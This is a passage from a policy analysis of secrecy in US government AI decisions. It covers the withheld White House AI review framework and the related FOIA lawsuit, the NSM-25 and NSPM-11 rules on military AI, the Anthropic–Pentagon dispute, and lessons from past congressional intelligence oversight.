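In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy within 30 days. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter calling on the White House to release its AI framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that a lack of accountability would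 probably cost the government public trust. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy had begun seeking the documents on 7 August with Freedom of Information Act requests to BIS, the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. For both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, it asked for the text, the names of the companies involved and records identifying the legal authority. It also asked the agencies to process the requests quickly.

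ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days, citing "limited resources" to search for the records. The science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way, which restarted the office's deadline. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge their requests within ten days. On 1 September, the group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would make them process the requests quickly.

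Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose much of their value if they came late. Congress was debating the law behind GOLD EAGLE, California legislators were considering AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and new models were already going through the review. The group also argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified. The executive order classified only the benchmark, a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, and the government had disclosed it to private companies.

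The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

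ONCD answered for all four offices on 30 October. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Protect Democracy posted the letter along with its *Vaughn* index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents:

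| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute) and 5 (internal advice and privilege) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

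The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and the executive order did not classify the framework. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a record. Or they may have classified it from the start and the official was careless, in which case anyone who saw the text at the August briefing should have had a security clearance. The letter warns of "grave damage to national security", but Bot Mutiny's account does not mention who classified the framework or when.

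The government's other grounds are also debatable. For Exemption 3, it cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the law that protects companies in GOLD EAGLE. That law seems better suited to information that companies share about threats than to a framework that officials wrote. Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, but officials had described the framework as complete. However, ONCD also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

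Exemption 4 is easier to defend for the emails and letters. The government argues that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes. A company wouldn't want its rivals to see such a list, and criminals could use the names to find organisations with access to a powerful unreleased model.

Judging from the index, it appears that developers submit customers' names and the government clears some or all of them. Officials were doing this by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework and more than a month before the deadline for setting the threshold. They were still doing it on 17 September, after Protect Democracy had sued.

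For legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order of 24 May, which discusses the powers of ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no terms for participation in GOLD EAGLE. They may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them.

A judge could still reject any of these exemptions or order the government to release part of a record. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on them in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November.

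### One model's path through the process

A US company finishing a closed model that can break into well-defended corporate networks might decide to take part in the voluntary review. The table shows what different people would know in that case if officials disclosed only what the order requires and nobody leaked anything.

| Step | Developer | Congress | Rival company | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
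| The company asks whether its model is covered | Knows the framework's terms, if officials briefed it | Knows the order, but not that the company has asked | Knows the terms only if officials briefed it too | Knows that a review process exists |
| The NSA tests the model and its director decides | Probably learns the result, but uncleared staff may not learn the reasons | Receives no required report | Can't check whether officials treated both companies alike | Doesn't know that the test happened |
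| Officials examine the model for up to 30 days | Knows that they have access, but may not learn everything they find | Would have to ask for the findings | May suspect a review if a launch is late | Finds out if the company announces it, as Google did |
| The company and officials choose trusted partners | Knows which customers officials cleared | Doesn't automatically receive the names | May hear from a customer they share | Doesn't know the names or the criteria |
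| The company releases the model, changes it or holds it back | Knows what officials asked for | Sees any release, but may not know about the request | Sees any release and can test the model | Can use a released model, but can't tell why it was late |

Hickok objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Officials could still choose to tell Congress more, and a legislator could demand a briefing.

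The developer knows the most, but it probably doesn't want to publicize that officials found its product dangerous. A rival that suspects unfair treatment would struggle to prove it without the benchmark or the other company's results.

### The case for the process and the case against it

The best reason for classifying the benchmark is that adversaries could learn from it. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that publishing the tests could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

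Defenders of the wider secrecy have cited national security and said that the framework is still changing. The second reason is weak, since agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them. If officials fear that companies would treat an early version as settled law, they could label it a draft.

Supporters can also point out that the process is voluntary. A company can refuse the terms, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But after 12 June, every developer knew that the government could make a company withdraw its newest models within hours. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The legal commentary on Mondaq warned that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing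 System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

Nobody has shown publicly that officials threatened a company that refused to take part. Because participation is voluntary, major developers can stay out, which the Congressional Research Service warned could leave gaps. The list of participants is secret, so the public can't tell whether any major developers have stayed out.

Christopher Koopman's complaint, that companies can't contest a benchmark they can't see, also applies to the unpublished framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller companies also fear that rules discussed with a few large laboratories will favour those laboratories and their closed models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*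 (2026).

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has warned about an agency that both judges AI models and uses them. The NSA defends American networks, but it also spies on foreign ones. A software flaw found by a new model can be useful to the NSA's spies until someone repairs it, while trusted partners want the model so that they can repair flaws quickly. In NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June, the president also encouraged wider use of these systems by telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

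The NSA's experience breaking into networks also makes it good at the job, because its staff know what a dangerous hacking tool looks like. The order requires the NSA director to consult CISA, whose role is defensive, but does not let CISA overrule the director. A civilian body that could see the test results and publish its disagreement would be a stronger check, and CAISI could have filled that role if officials had let it keep publishing.

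### What remains unknown

The government has not disclosed which models it has designated as covered, or whether the NSA has applied the same threshold to each. The index mentions partners cleared for early access to a covered model, so officials seem to have treated at least one model as covered.

Outsiders also do not know whether any developer has refused to take part, changed a model because of the review or quietly abandoned a release, or whether the framework still matches the 31 July version. Officials could answer some of these questions without revealing a test or a customer list, for instance by publishing how many models they have reviewed and how many they asked companies to delay.

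## How are military and intelligence uses of AI decided?

Presidents set broad rules for military and intelligence uses of AI in memoranda to their agencies, and the agencies write more detailed directives. Officials then agree on terms with each company whose models they buy. Congress funds the agencies and can pass laws that override these documents, but it doesn't vote on the documents themselves.

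### The 2024 rules

President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Its main text was public, but a classified annex covered sensitive matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI. Biden also told officials to write more specific rules and publish them as far as feasible. They published these rules as the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

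The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill, but only if they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

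Other uses counted as "high-impact", such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty. Before using AI for these, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and risks, and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish the total number of waivers every year.

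These rules still left a lot hidden. Agencies sent their lists of high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser, not to the public, and a count of waivers doesn't show which safeguards an agency dropped. NSM-25 required annual reports to the president but none to Congress. Legislators could learn about waivers indirectly, because privacy officers had to include them in reports that go to congressional committees under a 2007 law.

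### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He argued that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and left agencies dependent on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the new policy as getting the most advanced systems to soldiers and intelligence staff while ensuring responsible use.

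| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A public list of specific uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Classified annex | Accompanied the memorandum | Due within 90 days |
| Detailed rules for agencies | Public as far as feasible | A governance policy due within 90 days, with no instruction to publish it |
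| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safeguard; agencies publish the total | Let an agency keep using a company it would otherwise drop; two White House advisers receive reports |
| Reports to Congress | None required | None required |

NSPM-11 requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This new rule also covers subcontractors, and the memorandum's waivers are exceptions to it. One of the policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

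An agency head can exempt a company for up to a year and must report the exemption to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days. The Pentagon could therefore drop a company while an intelligence agency kept using its model under an exemption, and the public might wrongly conclude that the whole government had stopped using it.

White House officials also review some guidance before anyone outside the executive sees it. Defence and intelligence agencies must send a joint AI security strategy to four of these officials, and methods for testing AI systems to two, "for review prior to publication". Governments often review drafts this way, and the wording at least suggests that the agencies will publish something. But they need only publish the testing methods "where appropriate", and can write them at whatever classification level they think fits. Other clauses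 provide for helping companies vet staff, create a reserve of outside AI experts and assign work to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law and protecting civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in this provision. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he notes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI. He is less sure that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

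The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that agencies lost their practical instructions for protecting rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", since the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the memorandum doesn't define the uses it bans or explain how anyone would enforce the bans. Even if a commander is accountable to a superior, the two could agree on an interpretation of "unlawful surveillance" that no legislator has seen.

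### Late rules for autonomous weapons

Officials had until 3 September to issue the classified annex, the governance policy and a new version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The security strategy and testing methods were due by 3 October. NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to announce the annex, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is late.

The weapons policy is easier to check because its existing version is public. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and last updated it in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. No new version was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline.

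The directive is public, but it does not show how officials apply it. It requires senior officials to review these weapons, yet DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still keeping quiet about its reviews nine months after the 2023 update. Legislators have considered a provision, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that would require the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, and explain why. The notice could have a classified annex.

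The new version's definition of an autonomous weapon will matter because a system outside it could avoid these reviews. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, wants the definition to include software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or missile that hits the target.

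The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Congress must authorise. A reporter obtained an internal memo of 30 November that discusses what to do without that authorisation. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, which is quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo also sets a deadline of 31 December for staff to confer with Congress, so the Pentagon hasn't shut legislators out. But it seems prepared to build much of the command before they agree to it.

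### How a contract sets policy

Hegseth made one of the most important decisions about military AI through a purchasing rule. In January 2026 he ordered the department to require that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Companies often forbid certain uses in their terms of service, but under this rule a soldier could use a model for anything the department considered lawful, whatever the vendor's usual terms said.

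He could do this without a vote in Congress, because contracting officers could put the clause into each agreement, and a company that disliked it could lose the business. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects officials to turn NSPM-11's broad principles into contract requirements too. Congress does sometimes write rules for these purchases. The 2026 defence act told the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

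### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model Claude, the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

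When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump and Hegseth issued directives against it on social media. In March the Pentagon sent the company a letter calling its products a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. The radio station WFMD reported that the letter was attached to a court filing.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. A California judge blocked the social media directives and one of the designations on 26 March, according to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The judge doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Just after acting against Anthropic, they kept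 pursuing a contract with it and wrote "we are very close here".

The federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the other designation, was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology" during a conflict, as MeriTalk reported. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges asked whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, and the third dissented. The majority found that the department had enough grounds to consider continued use of Claude a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering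 further review.

The courts applied different laws, so their rulings don't directly contradict each other. But the California ruling shows that judges won't always accept a security claim, especially when officials have left evidence that undermines it. If the Pentagon had quietly let the contract expire, Anthropic would probably have had a weaker case and the public would have learned much less. The lawsuits revealed the Pentagon's letter and part of the negotiations. Companies that accept the government's terms have no reason to file such documents in court.

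### What outsiders can check in a secret contract

OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, but the full texts of their agreements are not public. Some public information about such deals comes from anonymous officials. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop their usual safeguards for military use on unclassified systems. A senior defence official said anonymously that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful" terms for classified work.

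Suppose a company announces that its agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance. Outsiders can read any clause the company quotes, but they can't tell whether another part of the contract contains an exception or whether the two sides have since amended it. A Freedom of Information Act request would probably run into the exemptions for classified and confidential business information.

A contract's exact wording can greatly affect what it prohibits. A clause that forbids only "unlawful" surveillance adds little to existing law. An agency's lawyers might conclude that the agency can legally buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers and have a model search it for patterns. The contract would then allow this, even though many customers would call it mass surveillance. If a clause permits autonomous weapons that comply with Pentagon policy, officials could loosen the limit by rewriting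 that policy, Directive 3000.09, without changing the contract.

Outsiders have even less chance of checking whether the military obeys the limits. They would need records of what people asked the model to do, and on a classified network those records are likely to be secret. The developer may not have them either, unless the government lets some of the developer's cleared employees see them. The developer could try to enforce a limit by training its model to refuse certain requests. But NSPM-11's policy against vendors disabling systems discourages any contract that would let the developer switch the model off if it later discovered a violation. It could complain to officials or sue, but it might not be allowed to describe the violation in public.

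### Who should decide what is allowed?

The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned that the military might come to rely on a model and then be unable to use it in an emergency. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says officials worry about this because national security agencies now depend on AI systems that they did not build and can't replace on their own.

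This is a good argument against giving companies a veto over military operations, but it doesn't justify keeping the terms secret. Voters can't judge limits they have never seen, and most legislators may not know about them either. "Any lawful use" also leaves open whose interpretation of the law counts. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that NSPM-11 does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. Without a public rule, the executive's lawyers will usually be the first to set them.

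Some contract terms need protection because an adversary could learn from them which model helps analyse satellite images, or which networks it runs on. Officials could black out those details and still publish the clauses on surveillance and human control of weapons.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the main limits into law so that they bind every vendor and every administration. A company's own limits protect the public less reliably, because the Pentagon can switch to a competitor with looser terms. According to LawAI, drafts of the defence act for fiscal 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons and on buying AI. The legislators negotiating these provisions could more easily close gaps in the existing contracts if they could read those contracts.

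## What does the history of intelligence oversight show?

Since the 1970s, the US Congress has used committees and briefing rules meant to let a few legislators supervise secret programmes without revealing them. Congress would probably use the same ones for classified decisions about AI, so their record is a fair guide to what legislators could learn and do.

### How Congress built the system

Congress created the CIA in 1947 and left it largely alone for almost three decades. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees met its directors informally. In 1956 the Senate voted down a proposal for a joint intelligence committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy. Leverett Saltonstall, one of the few senators the CIA briefed, told colleagues that he would rather not know some of what the agency did.

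After the press revealed in 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill Fidel Castro and had opened Americans' mail, that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr., and that the NSA had collected millions of private telegrams from cable companies. These operations took place under presidents of both parties. The committee also blamed Congress for failing to supervise the agencies, and its work led Congress to create permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977.

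A 1974 law made presidents report the CIA's covert actions to as many as eight congressional committees. A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. In 1980 Congress cut the list to the two intelligence committees and required agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed".

The same law let the president limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to the "Gang of Eight": the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this exception to an idea from Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee. President Jimmy Carter had not told the committees in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Most members reportedly understood why, but Bayh suggested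 that presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

Congress had cut off military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Officials in President Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund the Contras anyway, without telling anyone in Congress. Legislators learned of the arms sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them.

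In 1991 Congress tightened the rules on covert action. Presidents now had to approve operations in writing, normally beforehand. A president who gave Congress no advance notice at all had to inform the full intelligence committees "in a timely fashion", which the legislators who negotiated the law took to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that deadline but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

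### What a Gang of Eight briefing allows

Members who attend a Gang of Eight briefing can't bring staff, take notes away, consult a lawyer or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. A member who suspects a gap in the legal argument for a new surveillance system therefore has to find the gap alone and from memory. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained about these limits in a 2006 letter to President George W. Bush.

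The eight can't veto an operation either, because the 1980 law specifies that covert action doesn't need Congress's approval. They can raise objections with the president or urge the committees not to refill the fund that pays for covert action, but they would have to tell the committees why. Peter Hoekstra, a senior Republican on the House committee, thought members had more influence than they admitted. He said he had once complained to President Bush and got a policy changed.

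Congress accepted some of these limits without having to. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, and expected the committees to write procedures for doing so. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Members who took part said the executive had insisted on whatever procedures were in use.

Presidents have also stretched the exception that allows restricted briefings. It applies to covert action, yet Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence in 2009, told senators that neither the warrantless surveillance programme nor the CIA's interrogation programme was covert action. If so, officials should not have restricted briefings on either. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the public record was inconsistent about whether the CIA programme was covert action.

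In 2009, the House intelligence committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide who attended briefings. President Obama's advisers threatened a veto. The law passed in 2010 instead requires the president to give written reasons for a restricted briefing. After 180 days, the president must either let every committee member see the information or explain why not.

### Surveillance without warrants

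In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without a court order if one party seemed to be linked to al-Qaeda, although a 1978 law normally required an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. He also approved other activities that stayed secret for longer. The fullest early public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community.

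President George W. Bush personally decided which officials outside the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme could know about it. Until May 2003 a single lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions that justified the programme. Yoo's supervisor learned of this work from the press. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he heard about the programme.

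The programme did have a regular review, because Bush had to renew it about every 45 days based on a new assessment of the terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who drafted the first assessments didn't know what they were for. If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, the agency's lawyers asked for more threat information or revisions. Staff who worked on later assessments called them the "scary memos". No intelligence director ever refused to sign one.

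On 25 October 2001, officials briefed four members of Congress on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The NSA gave 17 briefings to members and their staff before *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and about 32 more in the next 13 months. For most of this time, the presiding judge was the only judge on the surveillance court who knew about the programme. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, said no member of Congress ever suggested stopping it.

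After a briefing on a secret programme in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee since January, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities (CBS News). He blamed the security rules, which kept him from consulting staff or counsel (Media Matters, 2006). The journalist James Risen, quoted by the EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied. Rockefeller released the letter once the programme became public (UPI, 2005).

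Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller said he had raised concerns from the start. Cheney later suggested that Rockefeller had written the letter to protect himself, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*. Even if Cheney was right about the motive, Rockefeller's letter described the restrictions accurately.

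The serious challenge came from inside the Justice Department, where Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and reviewed Yoo's work with another lawyer, Patrick Philbin. Yoo had argued that Congress never meant the 1978 law to limit a president in wartime. But the law explicitly allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. Yoo's opinions also misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing.

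On 10 March 2004, while the Justice Department was refusing to approve the programme's renewal, the White House called in the Gang of Eight without inviting anyone from the department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle denied this. The Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community cite Gonzales's notes of the meeting but no notes by the members, and did not ask the members for their recollections.

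Bush renewed the programme the next day without the department's approval. Several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. A week later he stopped or changed the activities that the lawyers considered legally unsupported. The last authorisation expired in February 2007, after the surveillance court had begun issuing orders for the remaining work. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed broader interception of international communications than Bush had acknowledged. Congress might well have agreed to much of the programme in 2001 if he had asked.

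### The CIA's interrogation programme

In August 2002, CIA officers and contractors began using coercive techniques, including waterboarding (simulated drowning), on their first detainee. The main investigation is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, summarised it in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014).

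The CIA told the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders about its interrogation techniques in September 2002, after it had used them. Senator Bob Graham, then the chair, asked questions that the agency did not answer. CIA officials knew he would soon leave the committee and put off further briefings until he had gone, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). In an internal email, the agency's liaison to Congress called the delay a way to "get off the hook on the cheap".

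The other members learned of the techniques on 6 September 2006, the same day President Bush revealed the CIA's secret prisons in a speech. Hayden, who by then ran the CIA, mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as minimally harmful. CIA records describe much harsher treatment, including keeping one detainee awake for 180 hours.

The committee had no independent way to check what officials told it. In 2005 the CIA destroyed videotapes of interrogations, shortly after its lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them. In December 2007 Hayden defended the destruction partly by saying that Congress had never asked for the tapes, though the committee hadn't known they existed.

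The committee made progress once it could read the agency's own records. It sent staff to read the cables describing the taped interrogations, and in 2009 it voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme. Investigators went through more than 6.3 million pages and examined 20 cases in which the CIA had credited the techniques with stopping a plot or catching a terrorist. They concluded that none of the claims held up. In several cases, the government already had the information from another source.

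The CIA also kept accurate information from people in the executive branch. It initially did not tell Secretary of State Colin Powell about the techniques because officials feared he would "blow his stack". It gave inaccurate information to the Justice Department, whose lawyers were deciding whether the techniques were legal, and to its own inspector general.

The CIA disputed this account. It said it had briefed congressional overseers and "those the White House determined had a need to know", according to Roll Call's *CIA report leaves open questions about White House knowledge* (2014). Republicans on the committee, who had withdrawn from the study in 2009, argued that the agency had given the committee information through hearings, briefings and notifications. emptywheel's *Shorter GOP Intelligence* quotes and criticises this argument. The investigators interviewed nobody because a criminal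 inquiry was under way, so they relied on documents and on interviews the CIA had already conducted.

Those are fair reasons for caution about what individual officials intended, but they matter less for the dates of briefings or for testimony that the CIA's own cables contradict. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009, and the public first read the study's summary almost six years later.

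### Bulk telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law that widened surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks, let the government seek a court order for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the government persuaded the surveillance court that almost all Americans' calling records were relevant because investigators needed the whole collection to search for unknown contacts. Most readers of the law would have thought it covered only a suspect's records. Phone companies then gave the NSA daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long.

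The public could read the statute but not the court's interpretation of it. Members of the intelligence committees knew about the programme. The executive also prepared classified explanations for other members before Congress renewed the law in 2010 and 2011, but the House committee did not share the 2011 explanation with the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden warned that year that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned how officials had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant.

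The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked information about the agency's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded that the programme went beyond what the statute allowed (Hunton, *PCLOB report concludes NSA's bulk collection customer phone records unlawful*). The board, which had seen classified evidence, could not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States (quoted in beSpacific, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*). Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, issued dissents (Free Government Information).

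Congress twice renewed the law used for the bulk collection while the programme was secret. It ended the collection in 2015, two years after voters learned about it. Officials could have disclosed years earlier how they interpreted the word "relevant" in the law, without naming any targets. The public also can't read the rule that sets which frontier models are covered, because the threshold is classified.

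### Why Congress did not do more

Legislators sometimes lacked information, sometimes could not judge the information they had, and sometimes could have done more with it. The relative importance of these problems varied from case to case.

| Case | Not told | Told, but unable to judge | Able to act, but did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless surveillance | Most committee members, before the press revealed it | Rockefeller, who had no staff or lawyer to consult | Leaders who doubted the programme but did not press the White House to widen the briefings |
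| CIA interrogation | The full Senate committee until 2006; its leaders received late and inaccurate accounts | Members who had only the CIA's description of the techniques | The committee, which did not have staff read the interrogation cables until after the tapes story in 2007 |
| Telephone records | House members who never received the 2011 explanation | Members who read about the programme without expert help | A Congress that renewed the law twice, although its committees knew |

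Withheld or false information did the most damage in the interrogation case. Graham asked questions and got no answers, so a more determined committee would still have had trouble. Lack of expert help was most obvious in the surveillance case. In the telephone records case, the main failure was inaction, because informed legislators could have refused to renew the law.

Secrecy contributed to the other failures too, but Zegart argues it is only part of the problem. Even if officials told Congress everything immediately, she writes, members would still need to know what to ask.

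Members of the intelligence committees had little chance to learn. Only 5 percent of House Intelligence Committee members served for ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on the House Armed Services Committee. Graham said that learning the basics took up half of the eight years a senator could serve on the committee, a limit the Senate abolished in 2005. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff shrank from 40 to 34 between 1977 and 2007, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59 percent. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of members came in to read the classified material available to them.

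Members also had little to gain politically from oversight. Legislators rely on interest groups for information and campaign support, but Zegart found that only 4 percent of the 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Between 1985 and 2005, the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 161 for the Senate Banking Committee. These figures are now old.

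The intelligence committees don't control the agencies' money, which should have been Congress's strongest hold over them. The committees approve programmes, but a separate appropriations subcommittee funds those programmes as part of the whole defence budget. In fiscal 2010, each professional staff member of the Senate subcommittee was responsible for about $91 billion. Senator Kit Bond said it usually took about twenty minutes to go through the entire intelligence bill. Agencies that disliked an intelligence committee's decision could appeal quietly to the appropriators. Lee Hamilton, a former chair of the House committee, said agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" it. Proposals to merge the approval and funding powers failed, partly because appropriators did not want to lose theirs.

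### Directives that Congress never saw

Congress sometimes doesn't receive the policy at all. Presidents set much of their foreign and military policy through national security directives, which are usually classified and go only to senior officials. In 1991 a House subcommittee asked Congress's auditors to find out how the first President Bush was using them. The National Security Council refused to let the auditors see any of the directives.

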